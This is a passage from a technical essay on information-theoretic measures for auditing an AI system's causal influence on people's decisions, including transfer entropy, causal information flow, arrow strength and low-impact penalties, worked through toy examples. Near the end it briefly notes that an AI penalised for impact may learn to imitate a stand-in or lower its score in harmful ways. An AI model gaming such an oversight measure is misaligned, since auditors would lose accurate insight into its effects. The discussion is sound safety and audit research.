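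*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) explicitly includes the input distribution in its definition and calls it the intervention protocol. Causal entropy is the average uncertainty about the outcome after someone sets the source to a value drawn from that distribution. Causal information gain is the outcome's ordinary entropy minus its causal entropy.

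In their example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on temperature and advertising. Sales have 0.56 bits of mutual information with the number of people wearing shorts and 0.41 bits with advertising, so an owner who relied on mutual information would try to raise sales by getting more people to wear shorts rather than by advertising. The causal information gain is 0 bits for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

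The gain uses the uncertainty in ordinary circumstances as its baseline, whereas Ay and Polani's flow uses the average over the protocol. If the shop advertised every day, the flow from advertising would be 0, but the gain would still be 0.41 bits. The gain can also be negative if the protocol uses outputs that make behaviour less predictable than usual.

A difference of entropies can miss a large effect, as Simoes and colleagues acknowledge. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, a cause that is present one time in seven raises the probability of an outcome from 10% to 80%, which makes the overall probability 20%. Probabilities of 80% and 20% have the same entropy, so the difference is 0, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1.2 bits. The gain may suit someone who wants to control an outcome, but the flow is safer for detecting influence.

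### When the effect depends on the context

Janzing and colleagues argue that Ay and Polani's flow is not a satisfactory measure of causal strength. They propose five postulates for the strength of an arrow X→Y, though they don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy them:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still be compatible with the data.
- If X→Y is the whole graph, the strength is the mutual information I(X;Y).
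- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes (locality).
- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

The counterexample uses exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Z is a fair coin flip, X is a copy of Z with occasional errors, and Y = X XOR Z.

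A medical case can have this structure. A doctor judges half of scans benign and half malignant. An AI system reads the doctor's notes on each scan and gives an opinion that matches the doctor's 90% of the time. The doctor orders a second scan exactly when the two disagree.

If someone sets the AI's opinion to "benign", the doctor orders a second scan whenever their own judgement was "malignant", which is half the time. Setting it to "malignant" also leads to a second scan half the time. The flow is therefore 0, even though the AI's opinion determines whether each patient gets a second scan. The mutual information in the log is also 0.

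Imposing the doctor's judgement reveals the AI's influence. The AI's opinion then varies only because it departs from that judgement 10% of the time, and it fully determines the outcome, so the flow is the entropy of a 10% error rate, 0.469 bits. This flow approaches zero as the error rate does. Janzing and colleagues object that the link still matters in that limit, because it explains why there are no second scans.

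They also object that the imposed flow violates locality. Suppose the doctor formed a judgement after reading the AI's opinion, and all the frequencies stayed the same. Imposing the judgement would then leave the opinion at 50/50, and the flow would be 1 bit, even though second scans would depend on the opinion and the judgement in the same way as before.

Their own measure cuts the arrow from X to Y and feeds the open end with values of X drawn at their overall frequencies, independently of everything else. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the one after the cut:

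C(X→Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(y | x, z) / Σ P(x′) P(y | x′, z)]

In the medical case, cutting the arrow is like giving each doctor an AI opinion about another, randomly chosen patient. A decision that was certain becomes 50/50, so the strength is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit at any error rate. Janzing and colleagues show that the strength is always the sum of two parts. In this case, the parts are the conditional mutual information (0.469 bits) and the divergence between the actual 10% rate of second scans and the 50% rate that the cut would produce (0.531 bits).

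The table compares these measures on the examples so far. The context is the person's leaning, the deadline or the doctor's judgement. The last column gives the mutual information between output and outcome within each context when someone randomises the outputs at their usual overall frequencies.

| Example | Observed mutual information | Flow | Flow imposing the context | Arrow strength | Randomised, within context |
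|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, version 1 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser, version 2 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.122 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Office program | 0.205 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Second scan | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 1 | 1 |

The 0 in the last row is the disagreement that matters most to an auditor. An experiment that randomised the AI's opinions and looked only at the overall rate of second scans would find no influence, even though the opinion decides every case. Recording the context before the output appears and analysing each context separately avoids this error. The difference between 0.010 and 0.015 bits for the office program will rarely change a decision.

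The 0.122 bits for version 2 are useful in their own right because they leave out influence that the adviser merely passes on from the person's leaning. They come from the one recommendation in ten that goes against that leaning. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what a variable adds from what it inherits. If three authors take turns adding a section to a document, the last one contributes a single section but could have changed all three. Both are valid notions of influence, and the difference matters for a chatbot that mostly repeats its users' opinions. The paper rejects the imposed flow as a general definition of what a variable adds, because the flow's value can jump when a weak arrow disappears. It instead measures the contribution of each variable's own random variation.

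Both the flow and the arrow strength miss influence when causes are redundant. Suppose that three AI tools always give the same recommendation and a person follows the majority. Changing one tool's output doesn't change the person's decision, because the other two still form a majority. Each arrow has zero strength, but cutting all three together gives 1 bit, as in an error-correcting code that Janzing and colleagues describe. An auditor who tests the tools one at a time could conclude that none of them influences the person.

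### Single outputs and separate routes

The flow is an average over outputs, and Schamberg and colleagues take the average apart. Their specific total effect of an output x is

D( P(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σ P(x′) P(Y | do(x′)) )

The specific effect of x measures how much forcing x changes the distribution of outcomes, compared with letting outputs occur at their usual frequencies. Averaging it over those frequencies gives Ay and Polani's flow. For the adviser that recommends option 1 in 99% of rounds, that recommendation has a specific effect of 0.0002 bits, while the rare recommendation of option 2 has a specific effect of 1.36 bits. This difference is not visible in the flow of 0.014 bits. The specific effects are therefore more useful to an auditor worried about rare but powerful messages, though estimating them takes many examples of each rare message.

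The specific effect still concerns a distribution of outcomes. It can't show whether Tuesday's recommendation caused Tuesday's purchase.

Schamberg and colleagues also separate direct effects from indirect ones, which pass through an intermediate variable called a mediator. Suppose that a shopping assistant's recommendation makes customers keener on a product but also leads the seller to raise its price. The price is the mediator, and there are three ways to measure the parts:

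- The controlled direct effect holds the price at a chosen value and measures how much the recommendation changes purchases.
- The natural direct effect lets the price respond to the recommendation, but compares customers who see that recommendation with customers who see outputs at their usual frequencies.
- The natural indirect effect keeps the recommendation in front of the customers, but compares the price it produces with the prices that the usual outputs would produce.

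The total, direct and indirect effects are all Kullback–Leibler divergences, so none can be negative, and the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total. If the higher price exactly offsets the customers' enthusiasm, the total effect is zero, while the direct and indirect effects may both be large. Cutting arrows can't reproduce this result, because Janzing and colleagues' last postulate implies that a set of arrows with zero strength can't contain an arrow with positive strength.

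When the output, the mediator and the outcome are the only variables, the two main measures, the flow with the mediator imposed and the arrow strength, are both averages of the controlled direct effect. The flow weights each pair of output and mediator values as if the two were independent, while the arrow strength weights each pair by how often it occurs.

### Ay's revision

Ay (2021) returns to the problem in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* with a measure that needs no intervention. He points out that interventions disturb a system, so it is unclear how well they measure the flows in the undisturbed system. This is a realistic worry for audits, because people who notice that an adviser's recommendations have become random may stop following them.

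Ay's method requires knowing the rule for how the outcome depends on its inputs. It groups together values of an input that are interchangeable under that rule, whatever the other inputs are, and then computes mutual information using these groups instead of the individual values. In version 1 of the adviser, the person's choice doesn't depend on the recommendation, so both recommendations fall into one group and the flow from them is 0. In version 2, the recommendations stay in separate groups and the flow is 0.320 bits.

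This measure has a chain rule, which Ay and Polani's flow lacks: the contributions of several inputs, taken in order, add up to the information they jointly give about the outcome. Ay also shows that it has natural properties like those Janzing and colleagues postulated. But he defines it only for a system with several inputs and one outcome, and it can jump when the rule changes slightly. Suppose the person in version 1 copies the adviser in one round out of a thousand and otherwise ignores it. The two recommendations now lead to different outcome probabilities, so the measure jumps from 0 to about 0.32 bits, while Ay and Polani's flow rises to less than a millionth of a bit.

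## Cases where the two measures disagree

Transfer entropy and causal information flow agree in version 2 of the adviser example because the leaning affects the choice only through the recommendation, and because past choices don't help predict the next one. When either condition fails, the two measures can differ by a full bit for a choice between two options, and either can be larger.

### Prediction without influence

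In version 1 the adviser anticipates a choice that the person would make anyway, so the transfer entropy is 0.320 bits and the flow is 0. If the recommendation always matched the person's leaning, it would agree with the choice 90% of the time. The transfer entropy would then rise to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, while the flow would stay at 0. This adviser, whom the person ignores, would have a higher transfer entropy than the adviser in version 2, whom the person relies on. An auditor who ranks AI products by transfer entropy is therefore partly ranking them by how well they predict their users' choices.

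A hidden common cause can also distort the timing of a real effect. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) compares transfer entropy with interventions in simulations. In one system, both methods indicated that X affects Y. In another, transfer entropy was similar, but setting X changed Y over much shorter times than transfer entropy suggested, because an unobserved variable drove both X and Y over longer times. The same could happen with a budgeting app. Its advice might affect spending for a day, but if the season shapes both the advice and the spending, the logged advice would still predict spending weeks later.

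### Influence without prediction

Ay and Polani give an example of the opposite error. Two processes, X and Y, can each be in state 0 or 1. A fair coin decides which one starts at 0 and which at 1. At every step each process copies the other's last state, so they swap values forever.

X's last state determines its next one, so both entropies in the definition of transfer entropy are 0, and the transfer entropy from Y to X is therefore 0. To find the causal information flow, suppose someone sets Y to 0 or 1 with equal probability. X takes that value at the next step, so the flow from Y to X is 1 bit.

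Two processes that never interact can produce the same record as the copying pair. If each inverts its own last state and they start with opposite values, the records are identical, and the transfer entropy is again 0. But setting Y no longer changes X, so the causal information flow is also 0.

The purchasing manager could be in either situation. Suppose the adviser always recommends the supplier that didn't get the last order, and the manager always follows the recommendation. The orders alternate, the transfer entropy is 0, and the flow is 1 bit. If the manager instead alternates to keep both suppliers in business and never reads the messages, the log is the same and the transfer entropy is still 0, but the flow is also 0. A longer log wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but swapping one recommendation and checking which supplier gets the order would.

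In such cases, the flow depends on which states the auditor imposes. Ay and Polani write it with X's whole history imposed, but it is 1 bit only if the auditor imposes just X's latest state or nothing. If the auditor imposes X's last two states, Y can't vary because it has already copied the earlier one, so the formula gives 0. Imposing the manager's previous order would likewise determine the adviser's next recommendation and reduce the flow to 0.

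Transfer entropy is 0 in these examples because of a general limit:

T(A→B) ≤ H(Aₙ | Bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Transfer entropy can't exceed the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the person's past choices, so it is zero for an adviser who always says the same thing. A pill reminder that goes off every evening might be the only reason a patient takes the pill, yet transfer entropy would be zero because the log would show the same reminder and the same response every day. Causal information flow is also zero if the auditor uses outputs at their actual frequencies, so the two measures disagree here only if the auditor feeds in outputs that the system doesn't normally produce.

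### Recording the common cause

The obvious repair for version 1 is to log the leaning M and condition on it. This gives the conditional transfer entropy, H(B|M) − H(B|A,M). The formula omits the person's past choices because rounds are independent.

In version 1, the person follows the leaning 90% of the time whatever the adviser recommends. Both terms are 0.469 bits, so the difference is 0, which is correct because the recommendation has no effect on the choice.

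In version 2 the choice matches the leaning in 73.8% + 1.8% = 75.6% of rounds, so the first term is 0.802 bits. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty to 0.680 bits, so the conditional transfer entropy is 0.122 bits, while the flow is 0.320 bits. The auditor can now distinguish the two versions but will understate the influence in version 2 by more than half.

The missing part is the influence of recommendations that the leaning already predicts. Conditioning on M leaves only the variation in A that M doesn't explain, and the adviser departs from the leaning in one round in ten. In the table, only the rate at which the recommendation matches the leaning varies, and everything else is the same as in version 2.

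| Recommendation matches leaning | Transfer entropy | Conditional transfer entropy | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of rounds | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 70% | 0.320 | 0.272 | 0.320 |
| 90% | 0.320 | 0.122 | 0.320 |
| 99% | 0.320 | 0.014 | 0.320 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |

The person relies on the adviser equally in every row. In the last row, the conditional transfer entropy is 0 in both versions of the example, so logging the leaning no longer helps distinguish the two versions.

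Transfer entropy can miss an AI system's influence when its outputs are predictable. This is a serious problem for auditors, because software is often predictable. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, an auditor who logs the whole input and conditions on it will measure a transfer entropy of exactly 0, even if users do everything the program recommends. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random would score above 0, but the score would depend on how much randomness its operator had chosen. Better personalisation also lowers the score, since it makes outputs easier to predict from the user's recorded tastes.

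The 0.122 bits equal the flow with the leaning imposed, so they still measure the adviser's own contribution. But the 0.320 bits are the right figure for how much choices would change under different recommendations.

### Outputs that matter only in combination

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy can mislead even when the record contains every variable. In their first example, X is a fair coin toss at each step, and Y's next state is the exclusive or of X's and Y's last states. The same pattern would arise if an adviser told the manager at random to "stay" with the current supplier or "switch", and the manager always obeyed. Neither the message nor the previous order alone gives any information about which supplier gets the next order, but the two together determine it.

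The transfer entropy from message to order is 1 bit. The previous order also adds 1 bit if the message is already known. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the message and the previous order jointly, and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to one of them.

In the second example, two independent coins determine a third process, again by exclusive or. The transfer entropy from each coin to the third process is 0 bits, which understates the coin's influence. The conditional transfer entropy from each coin, given the other, is 1 bit. These add up to 2 bits, but the outcome contains only 1.

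James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's flow has the same fault, and their examples support this. The flow from message to order is 0 with nothing imposed, as it was for the second scans, and 1 bit with the previous order imposed. In the second example, the flow from each coin is 0 with nothing imposed and 1 bit with the other coin imposed. Intervening on both coins together also gives 1 bit. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, get the same results for two fair inputs. They add that fixing one input is a different experiment and correctly gives a different answer.

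Causal information flow removes the effect of common causes by intervening, but it doesn't assign a joint effect to one source. This is because the flow is still a conditional mutual information, as Tian, Hou and colleagues show in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022).

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If the manager's current supplier is 1, replacing "stay" with "switch" changes who gets the order. A firm investigating the adviser would want to know that, and the flow with the previous order imposed reveals it. Adding up such values across sources would be a mistake. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) adopts a definition under which purely joint information counts as flow. That can be reasonable. For example, an encrypted message carries information to someone who has the key, even though a reader without the key learns nothing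 from it.

### Splitting the information into parts

James and colleagues explain their examples with the partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either source provides. U₁ and U₂ are unique to one source. S is synergistic information, which only the combination provides. The other quantities follow:

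- I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S

Conditioning on a second source removes redundant information and adds synergistic information. Transfer entropy conditions on the target's past, so it contains both unique and synergistic information. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) had already split transfer entropy into these two parts, as influence that doesn't depend on the target's current state and influence that does. The instruction "buy from supplier 1" has the first kind of influence, while "switch" has the second because its effect depends on the current supplier.

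Goodall and colleagues describe their semantic transfer entropy as information "attributable uniquely" to the source's recent content, but a conditional measure also includes synergy, which is information the source provides only in combination with the target's past. This matters for conversations. If a user asks "Should I sell?" and a chatbot answers "yes", the answer helps predict the user's next message mostly in combination with the question.

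James and colleagues suggest that the unique part alone might be a good measure of flow. The adviser example is a reason to doubt that. Taking the recommendation and the leaning as the two sources, the equations give these values in bits, provided that no part can be negative:

| | Redundant | Unique to recommendation | Unique to leaning | Synergistic | Flow from recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
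| Version 1 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.211 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 | 0.320 |

In version 2, 0.198 bits are redundant because an observer could also get them from the leaning. But they reach the choice only through the recommendation, so they are part of its influence. In version 1, the redundant information is not part of the adviser's influence. The split describes what an observer could learn from each source, which differs from how each source affects the choice.

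The adviser example is also unusually easy, since the equations normally leave one of the four parts undetermined. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many proposed ways of fixing that part and finds no unique solution. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no decomposition can keep three basic properties of information at once: parts that are never negative, a chain rule, and values that stay the same when someone relabels the data. An auditor who reports "unique influence" would have to say which definition they used and which property it gives up.

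*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) takes a different approach, borrowed from cryptography. It measures intrinsic flow by an upper bound on the number of secret bits two parties could agree on if one saw X's past, the other saw Y's present, and an eavesdropper saw Y's past. The rest of the transfer entropy is synergistic, and the rest of the time-delayed mutual information is shared. The manager's alternating orders then carry 1 bit of shared flow, and the "stay or switch" orders carry 1 bit of synergistic flow. But all these values come from observed data, so they can't be used to tell the copying pair from its twin, and the adviser's 0.320 bits count as intrinsic in both versions.

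They also applied the method to the daily rises and falls of 252 stocks in the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2008. The index had a significant intrinsic flow to 80 of the stocks, and no stock had one to the index. They describe the index as driving those stocks, but since the index is a weighted average of its stocks, it is more likely that some stocks react to news later than others.

In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) argues that a causal decomposition has to start from interventions. The method takes the largest change in the average outcome that setting the sources could produce and splits it into synergistic, redundant, and unique parts. In one test, Jansma added words to phrases such as "this movie is" and measured the effect on a language model's rating of how positive the text was. "Horribly bad" had a strong redundant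 effect, because either word lowers the rating. "Not bad" had a strong synergistic effect, because the two words together mean something that neither means alone. The method still needs a definition of redundancy, and Jansma uses one of several possible definitions, the smaller of the two sources' effects.

Jansma's formula for exclusive or also indicates when an auditor is likely to miss a joint effect. If one input is 1 with probability p, changing the other input changes the average outcome by |1 − 2p|, which is 0 only at p = 0.5. Suppose a doctor and an AI system judge scans independently, each calls 10% of them malignant, and the doctor orders a second scan when they disagree. Changing the AI's opinion from benign to malignant raises the rate of second scans from 10% to 90%, and the flow is 0.211 bits with nothing imposed. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but partial cancellation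 could still hide much of an effect.

### An experiment with a cellular automaton

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures in a system whose rules they knew completely. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, and every cell updates at each step according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They used rule 54, which Jansma writes as

next state = (left OR right) XOR own state

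If the right neighbour is 1, the left neighbour makes no difference. If the right neighbour is 0, the left one decides the result. With independent fair coins for cells, the flow from the left neighbour, with the other two inputs imposed, would therefore be 0.5 bits. In the running automaton the researchers found these averages:

| Measure of the left neighbour's effect | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, history of 16 steps | 0.080 |
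| Conditional transfer entropy, history of 16 steps | 0.193 |
| Conditional transfer entropy, history of 1 step | 0.521 |
| Flow, with the other inputs imposed | 0.523 |

Most of the row settles into a background pattern in which cells repeat sequences of up to four steps. There, a cell's last sixteen states are enough to predict its next state almost perfectly, so both kinds of transfer entropy nearly vanish. But a cell with two states couldn't produce such a long sequence alone. It relies on its neighbours, and changing a neighbour would change the cell, so causal information flow remains strong, as in the smaller copying example.

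In a cellular automaton, transfer entropy is high mainly at gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the background. Causal information flow is about the same at gliders as elsewhere, because every cell follows the same rule. The two measures would probably differ in a similar way for an assistant that helps someone keep to a daily routine. Transfer entropy would be high on days when the assistant's messages accompany a break in the routine, while causal information flow would also include the assistant's part in maintaining the routine.

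The experiment also produced a case of prediction without influence. Lizier and Prokopenko measured transfer entropy from a cell two places away, which can't affect the target in a single step, and got a pattern much like the one for the immediate neighbour because the distant cell was correlated with a real cause. When they conditioned on the cells in between, the transfer entropy was correctly 0. The causal information flow was also 0, but they had to use the automaton's rule to calculate it because the record didn't contain every combination of states that the formula needed.

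### When conditional transfer entropy can replace the flow

Lizier and Prokopenko defend both measures, arguing that transfer entropy computed over a long history describes how new information from one part of a system reaches another, while causal information flow describes what causes what. They recommend using causal information flow first to find the causes, then measuring transfer entropy only from those causes.

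Sometimes nobody can intervene, the mechanism is unknown, and the data don't allow a back-door adjustment. For such cases they recommend conditional transfer entropy with a minimal history as the next best option, and they base this on the close match between 0.521 and 0.523 bits. They set three conditions:

- The history must contain exactly those past states of the target that directly affect its next state. That is one state for rule 54 and two for a system whose next state depends on its last two.
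- The condition must include the target's other direct causes.
- The crucial combinations of values must occur in the data. If a short circuit starts a fire only near inflammable material, and the record never shows that happening without some other trigger present, the measure can't reveal that short circuits cause fires.

The first condition is hard to meet without already knowing the answer. If the manager with the alternating orders follows the adviser, the previous order has no direct effect, so the right history length is 0 and the result is 1 bit. If the manager alternates out of habit, the right length is 1 and the result is 0 bits. Each result is correct in its own case, but the log doesn't show which length to use.

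For the second condition, Lizier and Prokopenko propose building the set of causes step by step, though they leave testing this to future work. The analyst picks the source with the most significant transfer entropy, conditions on it, looks for the next most significant source, and so on. This works on the adviser example if the log is long and includes the leaning. In version 1, the analyst picks the leaning first, because it has 0.531 bits against 0.320 for the recommendation, and the recommendation then adds nothing. In version 2, the recommendation comes first, with 0.320 bits against 0.198 for the leaning, and the leaning then adds nothing. The procedure therefore gives the recommendation 0 bits in version 1 and 0.320 bits in version 2, the same as the causal information flow.

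The procedure succeeds because the adviser sometimes departs from the leaning. If the recommendation always matched the leaning, the two sources would tie at the first step and the analyst would have no basis for choosing between them. The procedure would also fail on James, Barnett and Crutchfield's two-coin example, because neither coin alone predicts the outcome and the analyst would stop before selecting either.

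## Comparing the world with an output and the world without it

So far, both transfer entropy and causal information flow have mostly compared one output with another. An auditor may instead want to know what difference it makes that people received an output at all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed a measure of this kind for a whole AI system. They wanted a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without rearranging the world to achieve it, so they subtracted a penalty for impact from its reward:

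U = u − μR

Here u is the reward for the task, R is the impact, and μ is the weight given to impact. Defining R is most of the work, and an auditor who isn't training anything can use the definitions too.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's measures

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline the world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a probability above zero, the paper supposes that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. Impact is the difference between the distribution over worlds given X and that given ¬X.

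Any two such worlds will differ, if only in where their particles are. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore coarse-grain the worlds. They choose a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as equivalent if all these quantities match. If V is a full list of their values, the impact is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|, taken over all V

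The quantities can't be too closely tied to whether the AI is switched on. The AI's own electricity use would reveal this, but the whole county's might not, because the AI's share could be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

The probabilities are forecasts, so effects that nobody could foresee don't count. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of this, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but Alice's chances beforehand were about the same with either breakfast, so R is close to zero. Naiff and Goel (2023) agree in *Low-impact agency* that only predictable effects should count, since even lifting a finger can eventually change who is born. This seems right for deciding whether to release a system, but it doesn't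 help explain an outcome afterwards, such as why Bob lost.

The maximum is a poor choice for an audit, because every added quantity splits the cells into smaller ones. Suppose an output raises the probability of a purchase from 50% to 60%, so R is 0.1. If the auditor also records ten unrelated coin tosses, each cell becomes 1,024 times less likely and R falls to about 0.0001. Half the sum of the absolute differences over all cells would stay at 0.1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence wouldn't change either. With billions of quantities, R would be close to zero for any AI that left the future uncertain.

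Another of their measures is based on detectability. An observer receives a growing random sample of facts about the world, perhaps 50 years later, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. The measure is the smallest share of the facts that should be ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. An AI that had transformed the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small share would be enough. (Since a small share means a large impact, the measure would need inverting before it could serve as the penalty R.)

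They also suggest taking a large set of things that people might value and finding the largest change in the expected value of any of them. This would help because measures in bits don't show whether a change matters to anyone.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence fails here because X has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other, which makes the divergence infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein propose looking for a bounded divergence instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, but it is informative only after coarse-graining. Between distributions over fully detailed worlds, it would be exactly 1 bit for every AI, because each world either contains X or doesn't, so no world is possible under both distributions.

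### Conditioning on the switch

Armstrong and Levinstein condition on X instead of intervening to set it, and mention causal alternatives only in a footnote. In their set-up this makes little difference, because the gas blocks the signal at random. But people usually switch an AI on for a reason, and that reason may affect the outcome too.

The office program, for example, either suggests working late or stays silent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between days with and without a suggestion is 0.205 bits, but it falls to 0.007 bits if someone forces the suggestion on or off. An auditor who only compared the two kinds of day would therefore mostly measure the effect of deadlines.

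Conditioning causes a stranger problem in what Armstrong and Levinstein call the unsafe output channel. An AI with no impact would be useless, so they let it send a message O and leave the message's content out of the penalty, by comparing worlds that contain the same message:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

If the AI is off, a backup system sends a random message, so any message can occur in either world. The penalty is meant to block every route by which the AI could affect the world except the message, which can still be very dangerous. An adviser's influence comes through its messages, so this version of the penalty leaves out the influence an auditor is looking for.

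This comparison can also show influence where there is none. In version 1 of the adviser example, the person ignores the recommendation but takes option 1 in 82% of the rounds where the adviser recommends it, because the adviser knows their tastes. They take it in only 50% of the rounds where the backup system happens to recommend it, so R is 0.32 for the choice. In version 2, the person takes option 1 in 82% of rounds whichever system recommended it, so R is 0. Setting the message by intervention would give 0 in both versions, which is correct for a measure that excludes the message.

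### Letting a coin decide

The with-and-without divergence is closely related to causal information flow. Suppose a fair coin C decides whether a person receives an output. Let P be the distribution of the outcome Y with the output and Q the distribution without it. The fair-coin interpretation of the Jensen–Shannon divergence applies here directly, so

I(C;Y) = JS(P,Q)

Nothing affects the coin that decides whether the output is released, so the coin and the outcome have no common cause, and their mutual information is also a causal information flow. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two worlds is therefore the information flow from the release decision to the outcome. Applications of Ay and Polani's measure usually treat the content of the output as the source instead.

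An auditor can combine the two by treating silence as one more possible output. If the content of released outputs is also set at random, then

flow from output or silence = flow from release + (share released) × flow from content

When a message makes the manager put off a purchase regardless of which supplier it names, the flow from content is 0 bits. If every message causes a delay and the manager never delays without one, the flow from release is 1 bit. In version 2 of the adviser example, with only the choice recorded, the flow from release is 0 bits and the flow from content is half of 0.320, or 0.160 bits.

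### The adviser example

Without advice, the person follows their leaning 90% of the time in both versions. An auditor who records only the choice finds that each option has a probability of 50% with or without the adviser, so the divergence is 0 in both versions. Recording the leaning as well makes no difference in version 1, because the person still follows it 90% of the time. In version 2, the choice matches the leaning in 75.6% of rounds with the adviser and 90% without. The calculation has three steps:

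1. The average of the two worlds has a match rate of 82.8%, which has an entropy of 0.662 bits.
2. The entropies of the separate worlds are 0.802 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.635 bits.
3. The divergence is 0.662 − 0.635 = 0.027 bits.

The flow from content in version 2 is 0.320 bits, about twelve times as much. Reversing a recommendation usually reverses the choice, but without one, the person follows their own leaning, which usually leads to the same option.

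Someone who can see both leanings and choices could still tell the two worlds apart fairly easily, though someone who saw only the choices never could. When the adviser is active, each round gives the first observer an average of 0.124 bits of evidence that it is present. After about 27 rounds, the evidence would typically favour its presence by ten to one.

An auditor without access to the leaning might record the recommendation instead, since the system can compute it without showing it to anyone. In version 2 this doesn't help, because the choice agrees with the recommendation in 82% of rounds whether or not the person sees it. When the person doesn't see it, the two still agree because both follow the leaning. A divergence of zero therefore shows only that the recorded variables have the same distribution in both worlds. Recording more variables can never lower the true divergence, though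 estimating it then takes more data. The best substitute for the leaning is probably what people say they prefer before they see the output.

The coin doesn't have to be fair, but its bias affects the mutual information. If 95% of people in version 2 received the recommendation, the mutual information between release and outcome would fall from 0.027 to 0.005 bits. It is better to estimate the two distributions separately and then weight them equally.

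Rare harms hardly affect the divergence. If an output raises the probability of a serious accident from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence is only 0.003 bits. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose compares the log-odds of a specified harm with and without the answer. In this case the odds rise tenfold, which raises the log-odds by 3.3 bits. An audit of dangerous outputs should report a comparison like this one alongside the divergence.

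### Choosing the baseline

An output can be replaced with something other than silence. Armstrong and Levinstein consider putting a stand-in inside the AI's box, such as a human, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, so that a coherent message would no longer prove that the AI was on. They note that the penalty would then push the AI to imitate the stand-in perfectly.

The result can depend heavily on the stand-in. The table gives the divergence for version 2 with five stand-ins, assuming that the person responds to every recommendation the same way regardless of its source. With the adviser itself, the person's choice matches the leaning in 75.6% of rounds.

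| Replacement for the adviser | Choice matches leaning | Divergence, choice only | Divergence, choice and leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90% | 0 | 0.027 |
| Random recommendation | 50% | 0 | 0.051 |
| Always recommending option 1 | 50% | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Earlier model that matches the leaning in 80% of rounds | 69.2% | 0 | 0.004 |
| Human who matches the leaning in 90% of rounds | 75.6% | 0 | 0 |

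The zero in the last row means the AI has the same effect as a human adviser would, which could still be large. A human adviser is the right baseline for a firm deciding whether to replace its human advisers. If the firm would otherwise go back to an earlier model, that model is the right baseline. Silence is the natural baseline for testing a claim that a system doesn't affect decisions at all.

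The absence of an output can also carry information. If a bank's software normally warns customers about suspicious payments, they may take the absence of a warning to mean that a payment is safe. An abstention by Bengio and colleagues' guardrail might similarly alert readers that the system predicted harm. Armstrong and Levinstein point out a related problem with their own baseline, in which the AI fails to start. Its builders would probably just try to switch it on again.

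A disastrous baseline can also hide real harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road. If the AI did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect by comparison.

The auditor also has to decide when the output's absence begins. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three baselines, which for a customer who has used a shopping assistant for a year would be:

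- how the customer behaved before they started using it (the starting state);
- how they would behave now if they had never used it (inaction);
- how they would behave if it fell silent today (stepwise inaction).

The starting state is the easiest to observe, but using it as the baseline attributes to the assistant everything that changed during the year, including prices and the customer's income. Stepwise inaction isolates the latest output but treats the effects of all earlier outputs as given. For example, a driver who has relied on a navigation app for years may get lost on the day it stops working, but would have learned the roads if they had never had it. Comparing the app's output with silence today therefore partly measures the driver's dependence on the app.

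### When the divergence becomes a target

A system trained to keep its impact score low may learn to do so in harmful ways. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with simulated agents in small grid worlds.

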